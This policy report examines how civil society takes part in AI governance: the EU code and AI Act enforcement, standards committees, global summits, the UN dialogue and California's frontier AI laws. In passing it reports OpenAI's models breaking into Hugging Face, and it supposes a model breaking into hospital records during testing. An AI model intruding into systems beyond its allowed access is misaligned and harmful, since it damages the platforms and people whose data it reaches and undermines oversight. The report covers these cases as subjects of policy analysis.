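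The final code kept more of the requirement for outside evaluation, even though the AI industry disliked it. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, criticised the requirement again after the third draft. The code allows only limited exceptions. A provider that claims it cannot find a qualified evaluator must have searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the provider must give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

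One reason may be that the companies concentrated on copyright instead. A representative of a non-profit that works on AI governance told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft gave the companies much of what they wanted on this issue. For example, it replaced a duty to check the copyright status of data bought from others with a duty to make reasonable efforts to get information about it. Another reason may be that Bengio, one of the chairs, had long argued publicly that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, so advocates of outside evaluation did not have to persuade him.

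Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Some civil society groups, including Reporters Without Borders, had already left. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though staying let the Commission present the code as a joint product. Neither choice gave the groups much power, because the Commission needed signatures only from the companies.

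### Who signed, and who can still ask for changes

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", refused to sign. None of China's best-known developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, is on the list.

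Some companies that signed the code later presented commitments they had made in it as new. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the European rule on outside evaluation a year before they promised President Trump independent assessors in the White House accord. Their European commitment is more precise, and a regulator can check whether they keep it.

On the day of publication, the trade association CCIA Europe said in *AI Act* (2025) that the final code still put "a disproportionate burden" on providers. The industry therefore wanted a weaker text than it got, but the complaint doesn't show how far companies had already weakened the code, because a trade association has reason to complain about almost any result.

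Even elected politicians found it difficult to change the code after publication. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the AI Act requires providers to keep information about their models' energy use up to date, while the code seemed to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the member's concerns.

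### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission had no power to punish a breach. The Commission says its AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them about their safeguards. Companies that signed the code also belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply it. Civil society has no comparable place in these talks, which may settle how the code's general wording is put into practice.

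According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, inspect models, order a company to fix a problem, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations, which can include access to a model's source code. Because the Office hires these evaluators, they do not depend on the lab to invite them back. That dependence was the weak point in the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

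The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's accidents. No fine on a model provider had been reported by early December.

Campaigners worry that the Office is too small for its job. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Before the new powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use the powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said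 they wanted their view on record before the first decisions. Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google under a different law, so the Commission had reasons to hesitate that were unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

Outsiders now have one route they lacked during the drafting. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that any person or organisation can send the AI Office a complaint about a suspected breach, and that whistleblowers and businesses that build on a provider's model have separate channels. A women's rights group could use the complaint channel to report the biased hiring model. The group would still depend on the Office to act, whereas under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism it could see the company's file and take the company to court.

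The Office may need such reports. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### The advisory forum

Civil society has one guaranteed role in applying the AI Act. Article 67 creates an Advisory Forum that gives opinions and recommendations to the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* says the Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry. Members serve for two years and can have a second term.

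The forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the Commission had not announced who had been chosen. More than 35 organisations and researchers protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026). When the Commission created the forum in June, its AI Office had been in technical talks with the companies for about ten months. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a rights organisation that coordinated the letter, complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the forum missed the chance to advise on guidelines for high-risk systems and on a set of amendments to the act.

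The same organisation counts 36 members (21%) from bodies registered as non-profit, and argues that this falls short of the balance the law requires. The share from groups that represent the public could be even smaller, because trade associations are usually non-profit too. But the count leaves out academics, who may share many of civil society's concerns.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on November 16. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones. This gives civil society a larger share of the forum's leadership than of its membership. The AI Office also briefed members on its enforcement work at the meeting, telling them more than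 most participants in the code learned about the provider workshops.

The forum still only advises, and the Commission can disregard its opinions on frontier models. It also covers the whole act, from chatbot labels to medical devices, and is too new to have changed a decision. The first test of its influence will come when it gives an opinion that the Commission dislikes. Outsiders will be able to judge the result only if both the opinion and the Commission's reply are published.

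### The standards committee

Civil society organisations had objected that the code shifted responsibility for harms such as biased hiring from the model's provider to the businesses that build products with it. The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and its makers must manage risks and use suitable data. But the act leaves open how much bias is acceptable and how to measure it. Another rule-writing group, a private committee called JTC 21 that belongs to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards that are supposed to settle such questions. If the Commission approves them, regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the parts of the law the standards cover.

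The thirteen chairs who wrote the code were independent experts. In JTC 21, employees of the companies that will have to follow the standards help to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, identified 143 people who took part:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
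| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The researchers found most of these people through LinkedIn, because the committee does not publish its membership. The Commission told them there were more than 200 experts, so the count missed at least 57. There is probably a bias in who listed the work, although the researchers saw no reason to expect one. A consultant can win clients by advertising a place on the committee, while a trade unionist gains little from it.

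In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different picture, citing a survey of the committee's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's reply does not include the number of respondents. If some consultants described themselves as independent, the survey would count them in that majority, so the two figures may be closer than they look. Neither figure is evidence that civil society alone has close to half the places.

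Fees explain part of the imbalance. Experts reach the committee mainly through national standards bodies, most of which charge for membership. A company with offices in ten countries can easily afford to join ten of them and argue the same point in ten national committees before Europe-wide talks begin. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands with very similar opinions, and said "they all have the same line manager."

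Time is probably a larger obstacle. The work lasts for years, experts usually pay for their own travel, and one non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European trade union federation ETUC, said that taking part and gathering her members' views was a full-time job. An official said that in one national committee, about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A company that can lend an engineer for two years is much more likely to supply one of those five than a charity that can spare an employee for two days a month.

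The EU funds four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. On average, the trade union confederation ETUC gets about €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, but this has to cover their work on all standards, from toys to AI. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and the small-business group leads the working group on risk management. According to the Commission, EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs, but they still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of expertise.

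The four organisations have limited influence because they can speak in the committee, but only national delegations can vote on a draft. Each delegation takes its position from a national committee, where companies are often the largest group. Two of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from civil society, as did 4% of the members of France's. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. Delegation heads must follow their country's agreed position, but they have the time to help shape it.

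The companies have still lost at least one important argument. Many of them wanted the committee to adopt an existing international standard for managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. Experts on the committee objected, and the Commission concluded that the standard did not meet the act's requirements. The act's wording seems to have mattered most, since it explicitly covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed that part of the work by more than a year.

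Outsiders cannot easily follow such arguments, because under the committee's code of conduct participants must not reveal who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including publication of members' employers and consultants' clients. The Commission refused, saying that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs. In April 2026, in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman replied that important questions about transparency remained. The Commission's objection is a good reason not to ban company engineers from the committee, but it does not apply to publishing who employs them.

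## International summits and the United Nations dialogue

Europe's code and standards apply to companies that offer AI in the EU. Governments have also sought wider agreements, first at a series of summits that began in 2023 and, since July 2026, in a United Nations forum open to every country. People who think broad participation weakens safety rules often cite the summits, because the promises about dangerous models became vaguer as more participants were invited.

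### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Who came | Civil society's access | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society | Present on the first day; on the second, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies | 28 countries recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; the smaller group agreed that governments should help test new models |
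| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders and lab chiefs by video, then ministers in person | Some groups joined the ministers' day, but companies gave their promises to the British and South Korean hosts | 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and to hold back any model that exceeded them |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | A steering committee and working groups, but restricted access to the main summit | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused |
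| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments, companies, researchers and the general public | Sessions in the official programme, but no entry on the day of the prime minister's speech | About 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits |

No public account shows civil society taking part in the sessions where governments and companies settled the final wording. Diplomats negotiated the Bletchley declaration before the summit opened, so even the guests on the first day came too late to change it.

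The organisers wanted a small meeting. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the planning, said the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people attended, according to Forrester's *UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity*.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter of protest. Connected by Data coordinated it with the digital rights charity Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The signatories' main complaint, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), was that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In the passage that UNI Global Union quotes, they also called the summit a "closed-door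 event" that was too focused on speculation about existential risks, when people were already suffering other harms.

The complaint about exclusion was partly right. The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has a long section for academia and civil society, including prominent critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But most of the organisations in that section are universities, think tanks and technology charities, and none is a trade union. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired, and the list supports her claim that working people had no seat at the table.

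Of the summit hosts, India did the most to involve outsiders. Before the summit it set up working groups and approved a programme of outside events, one of which drew more than 400 people. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), written by the people who ran that event, credits India with making room for groups from poorer countries. But it finds that hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels while keeping it away from the agenda and the decisions. It also notes that the summits have no permanent secretariat and that nobody tracks the promises made at them. A charity that gets a sentence into a declaration therefore has no reliable way to find out whether any government acted on it.

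### Whether wider participation weakened the promises

The safety promises grew stronger before they weakened, so their timing does not match the growth of the summits well. In Seoul, six months after Bletchley and with a similarly restricted guest list, companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those thresholds. The promises weakened sharply nine months later in Paris, where the statement dealt mainly with access, jobs and energy.

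The India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi continued in the same direction. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) describes a voluntary charter on sharing AI resources and support for open-source applications. Dawn (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

Changes of government are one explanation for the drop. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. Britain had also changed government since Bletchley, but it said it did not sign in Paris because the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

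The hosts' economic aims also mattered. France had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit and added topics such as jobs and culture before Trump won the US election in November 2024, so his victory cannot explain the new agenda. President Macron used the occasion to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* criticised the investment announcements and a turn towards deregulation. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) similarly criticises India's closeness to technology companies whose money it wanted.

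China's position changed less than America's. China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, though not the ministers' statement in Seoul. The United States went from helping to lead the safety effort to resisting international rules. A declaration that both countries would sign in 2026 probably had to leave out anything resembling an international rule.

Blaming the wider guest list for weakening the text requires identifying which newcomers weakened it. Civil society groups had little opportunity to do so because they were not in the drafting sessions, and many of them wanted stricter rules. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its 2026 dialogue, which provide some evidence of what different groups want. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to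 put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, institutions and computing power. Most other groups put safety first.

On that evidence, inviting more governments could well make a summit focus less on safety, while inviting more charities and academics would more likely return its focus to safety. The finding calls for some caution because people who write to the UN are not typical of the public, and those who put safety first may not all have meant catastrophic risks.

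Other evidence gives the dilution argument more support. The Bletchley letter called for less attention to catastrophic risk, and later summit hosts did give the subject less attention. Global Partners Digital, itself a civil society group, found the New Delhi programme so broad and fragmented that it was hard to build a coalition behind any proposal. The group now wants civil society to pursue a short list of goals, such as red lines for certain uses of AI and common rules for reporting incidents. But the fragmentation came at least partly from the agenda, which India could have narrowed without inviting fewer people.

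Competition between labs also weakened the Seoul promises. In the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic, which had signed the Seoul text, dropped its own promise to stop training, and no summit had the power to prevent that. The change of government in Washington, the hosts' economic plans and this competition probably explain more of the decline than participation does. Four summits are too few to be sure, since the guest list and the politics changed at about the same time.

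### The G7 lunch

The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 is a useful comparison because it was small and took place in the same political climate. Executives from Meta, Salesforce, Mistral and several startups joined the three lab chiefs at the leaders' lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented.

This meeting suggests that small summits do not reliably produce strong safety commitments. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on making the internet safer for children, but Tanner and colleagues report no new commitment on frontier models. Beyond child safety, the AI talks mainly covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for companies to report how they manage risks, although it had been updated only a month earlier.

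The lunch was still valuable to the lab chiefs because they could present their idea of a US-led coalition to several heads of government at once, before any government had committed to a plan. Civil society groups had no comparable meeting at any of the four summits. The final declarations are a poor measure of how much such access matters, because a leader may remember an argument from the lunch when she reviews a draft months later.

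### The United Nations dialogue and its scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond. Neither can make binding rules, and neither covers military uses.

The UN's AI panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regions, and the General Assembly appointed them over American objections. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code, chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, presented in July 2026, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents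 can do, and documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental illness. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and was open to all 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the ambassadors who chaired it, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Many member states may therefore not have sent anyone.

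A meeting of this size can easily run out of time for discussion, since three-minute statements from all 193 states would take almost ten hours. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted speeches and suggested regional consultations, open written submissions and explicit targets for a balance of participants. The UN invited written submissions over six months. In Geneva, the organisers arranged the plenaries around four themes, including safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, and followed them with a session for all kinds of participants.

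Outsiders can speak at the dialogue, but governments decide its outcome. After the co-chairs summarise the discussion, governments negotiate any common position among themselves. On the five-level scale of participation, everyone else is only consulted.

The first session of the United Nations dialogue produced no agreement on frontier models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system of governance and proposed a pledge on child safety. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. Two weeks later, at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts were fairly positive about the dialogue, and more than one called it the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the talks had stayed abstract.

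Right after the session, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, brought participants together to discuss it. They asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda and what happens to the submissions. The request is reasonable because a charity in Nairobi that wrote one of the 1,500 submissions would struggle to tell whether anyone had used it. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the coalition, a group of 41 governments, also said the dialogue's success depended on inclusion.

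There may be little time to improve the process. The panel has a three-year term, but the dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### A treaty drafted without observers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, has gone further than the UN. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, notes that the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

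Civil society groups had observer status on the committee that negotiated the treaty. In January 2023, the committee moved the drafting into a smaller group, open only to countries that might join the treaty. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States, which took part although it is not a member of the Council, had asked for the change because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to non-government representatives. Observers could still comment when the full committee met, but by then the governments had bargained over the wording.

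Privacy can help diplomats, because a delegation that must defend every concession in public may make none. The committee also published several drafts, so outsiders could follow the text. But they could not see the arguments for each change, which would have been the most useful to answer.

The final treaty has four large gaps:

- A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.
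- It does not cover national defence.
- It generally leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- It applies directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the treaty's obligations or choose other measures to deal with the risks.

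The treaty therefore covers a police force that uses a chatbot to assess suspects, but mostly does not cover a lab training an unreleased frontier model. An exception might be a test in which the model broke into hospital records, which could count as interfering with patients' rights.

Civil society organisations had publicly urged the negotiators to treat companies and public bodies alike, and to drop the blanket exemption for national security. The security exemption stayed, but they got a compromise on companies that requires governments to at least do something about the risks from private firms. Seats in the drafting group might not have changed either result, because observers had no vote and the United States could always refuse to join. Still, the treaty weakens the argument that keeping outsiders away protects strong rules, because governments wrote these exemptions without outsiders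 present.

### Countries outside the main AI powers

Most countries have no frontier lab and little influence over one, although their citizens use the models these labs build. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African research group, warned in its *Submission to the UN call for written input* that present conditions risk steering AI to benefit "a handful of powerful states" and other powerful actors.

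These countries can join groups led by either of the main powers, but those powers have largely set the terms. The United States runs Pax Silica, an alliance on supply chains for chips and AI that had 24 signatories by the summer. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and will probably host in Shanghai. Experts at the private discussion noted that the organization had few African participants and no Western ones, and some saw it as more symbolic than likely to produce clear commitments.

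China has also supported a larger role for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a system centred on the UN. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the China-based World Internet Conference, and most of the named contributors work at Chinese companies, universities or state bodies.

Giving smaller countries seats on an international body may not give their citizens a say. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* that African members hold eight of the seats and that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair. More than 30 organisations, many from Africa,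 Asia and Latin America, protested that civil society and academia seemed to be missing. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they asked for seats on the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work. A president who represents his country may have little interest in raising complaints about how its police use AI.

The same letter praised the UN dialogue for trying to include civil society. This praise is useful evidence because the signatories had good reason to notice if the dialogue had left them out too.

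Most of the 84 signatories of October's letter on human rights also came from countries outside the rich West. MAP-AI, a project that the Global Network Initiative runs with a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi, published the letter. The signatories mainly ask governments to base AI rules on international human rights law, make them through open processes even when the matter is urgent, and build on several existing institutions instead of creating one treaty and one global regulator.

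The second request is aimed at the kind of hurried bargaining that took place in Washington. The signatories accept that the risks lab leaders describe are serious, but do not want them to draw attention away from harms that researchers have documented for years, such as the exploitation of workers who label data. They also argue that outsiders can guard against regulatory capture and abuse by governments. The drawback of their third request is that a small charity would have to follow several sets of talks at once. A single regulator would be easier to follow, but also easier for a powerful government or company to dominate.

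Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. MAP-AI held an online workshop in May 2026 with the Swiss government office involved in planning the summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The foundation ICT4Peace had already sent Swiss officials a report based partly on a workshop with 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society. Both efforts came more than a year before the summit, early enough to affect the agenda. Comparing the groups' proposals with the final programme will measure their influence better than counting attendees.

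African campaigners and experts have also created their own body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council. It will advise governments on AI rules, public participation, local languages and data ownership (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*). It will also study how AI policy affects democracy, a pressing subject in Kenya, which votes in 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*).

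The new public-interest council differs from the Africa AI Council of Smart Africa, an alliance of governments. Smart Africa's council has seven ministers and eight independent members, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, so it has more direct access to government. The public-interest council can criticise ministers more freely but only advises them, and no African government can make a Californian lab delay a model. The public-interest council's best way to reach the labs may be through the African leaders on the ITU's commission, who meet several of the companies' executives there and could choose to raise its concerns.

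## Open comment and expert panels: national AI policies and California's frontier AI law

National governments often consult people outside their talks with companies by publishing a call for comment, which anyone may answer, or by asking a small group of experts for a report. California did both before passing the first American state law on frontier AI. It published the advice at each stage, so outsiders can compare it with the law.

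### Calls for comment in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared calls for comment on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries partly because all three publish the comments they receive. They sorted respondents by type, checked how officials publicised each call, and looked for evidence that anyone had used the answers.

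| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Powerful models that anyone can download |
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 |
| Responses | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 | 326 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, companies 24% | Academia 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 74%, companies 9% |
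| Civil society | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| What officials published afterwards | A response linking people's concerns to planned measures | A final roadmap, six days after the call closed | A report that did not show what the comments had changed |

Australia received about 19 responses per million people, while the United States and Colombia each received between one and two. Aaronson and Moreno blame the low numbers on poor publicity. American officials announced their call for comments in an official notice and in speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia's ministry posted its call on social media only five days before the deadline, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Australia did more to involve people, holding an online town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables for another 204. During Australia's consultation, a royal commission also reported on Robodebt, a scheme that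 had unlawfully used algorithms to reclaim welfare payments, and this may have made people more willing to respond.

The calls were also hard to answer. The American one had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. A nurse worried about hospital security probably cannot spend a week on such a list the way a lawyer at a technology company can.

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Individuals gave their sector of work on Colombia's form, so a professor writing on her own behalf counted as academia, while in the United States she might have counted as an individual. Colombia's figures therefore don't prove that universities replied as institutions, but they suggest that few people outside professional circles took part.

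The three governments handled the answers differently. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used them to refine the roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and highlighted no changes. Australia set up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards, and its response cited particular submissions, including ones from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual.

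Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was really responsive to them. This seems too harsh on Australia, which named a measure and the submissions that had asked for something similar. But the expert group was a modest concession, and its term ended in September 2024.

A study of documents cannot show what officials thought when they read the comments. They may have ignored a proposal, or discussed it and rejected it for a good reason. Documents also cannot show whether Australia would have appointed its experts anyway. Colombia consulted academics and companies before it published the draft, so the draft probably already included some outside advice.

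### Ten thousand comments on the American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's 2025 call for comment drew a much larger response. In January, President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. In February, the White House science office asked the public which policies the plan should include, with a deadline of March 15. It received 10,068 comments and published them in April. The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on July 23.

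Individuals wrote most of the comments, and many objected to companies training models on copyrighted work without permission. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers signed a single letter on the subject. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, built a searchable database of the recommendations, which shows who asked for what but not which requests officials acted on.

The large labs agreed on some requests and disagreed on others. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws and to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted material. Google also asked for federal rules that would override state ones, and for flexible copyright law. Meta defended openly available models. Anthropic asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports and to test models for national security risks.

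The plan called for much of what the industry wanted, including faster permits for data centres, more use of AI in government, and support for open models. Overriding state laws would have required Congress, but the plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some kinds of funding, a weaker version of what OpenAI and Google had requested.

The plan also gave people worried about safety some of what they wanted. It supported research into how models work and how to control them, government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen. These measures placed few new duties on the labs, and Anthropic had also asked for some of them, so it is hard to tell whose request succeeded.

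Artists did worse, because the plan did not address copyright, the subject of many comments. At the launch, Trump said companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book used to train a model. The plan promised workers retraining and research into AI's effects on jobs, but no new bargaining rights. Dozens of labour, environmental and consumer groups called for a "People's AI Action Plan" in response.

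A close match between the plan and the companies' letters is weak evidence that the letters had much effect. In his January order, Trump had already set the goal of American dominance in AI and directed officials to remove rules that stood in its way. Companies could read the order and ask for things the administration already wanted. They also had other ways to reach the White House, and private conversations may have mattered more than the letters.

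The design of the call made respondents' influence especially hard to trace. The administration published no draft to compare with the final plan. Because the plan was not a regulation, officials had no legal duty to answer important objections. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their comments without attribution, so a respondent who recognised her own idea in the plan could not prove it was hers.

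### California's vetoed bill and the governor's experts

California came close to regulating frontier AI in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon.

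Civil society had an unusually strong role in SB 1047 because in California an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, meaning it proposes the bill, helps draft it and campaigns for it. The sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. They had no vote, but they could work on the text from the beginning, while participants in a call for comment see it much later or not at all.

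OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did several Democrats in Congress and some academics, who feared it would harm open models and university research. Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. For example, he dropped a proposed regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

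Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop safeguards:

- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's Supreme Court
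- Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley

All three were well qualified, but Newsom chose them, and none represented workers, patients or consumers. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill, had invested in her company, World Labs. A critic could reasonably have expected the report to recommend very little.

The group published a draft on March 18, 2025 and took comments from anyone until April 8. Commenters had only three weeks, but they had a full draft to respond to, unlike those who wrote to the White House that spring. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed on June 17. It kept the draft's main recommendations and added newer evidence, including companies' own findings that their models were getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. That evidence appeared after the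 draft, so the comments may not be the main reason the group added it.

The experts declined to support or oppose any particular bill. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that outside researchers get legal protection when they examine models, and that the state collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. They pointed to the tobacco and oil industries, where companies knew about the dangers of their products long before the public did.

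### What the law kept

Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, which initially dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the final report, he added rules on transparency and accident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
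| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Public report on each new model | No separate report | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Supports outside assessment and protection for researchers | No audit, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Accident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Yes, starting with a narrow set of harms | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
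| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Yes, and discusses covering contractors | Mainly employees who deal with serious safety risks |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Not a main recommendation | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | Not a main recommendation | Dropped |
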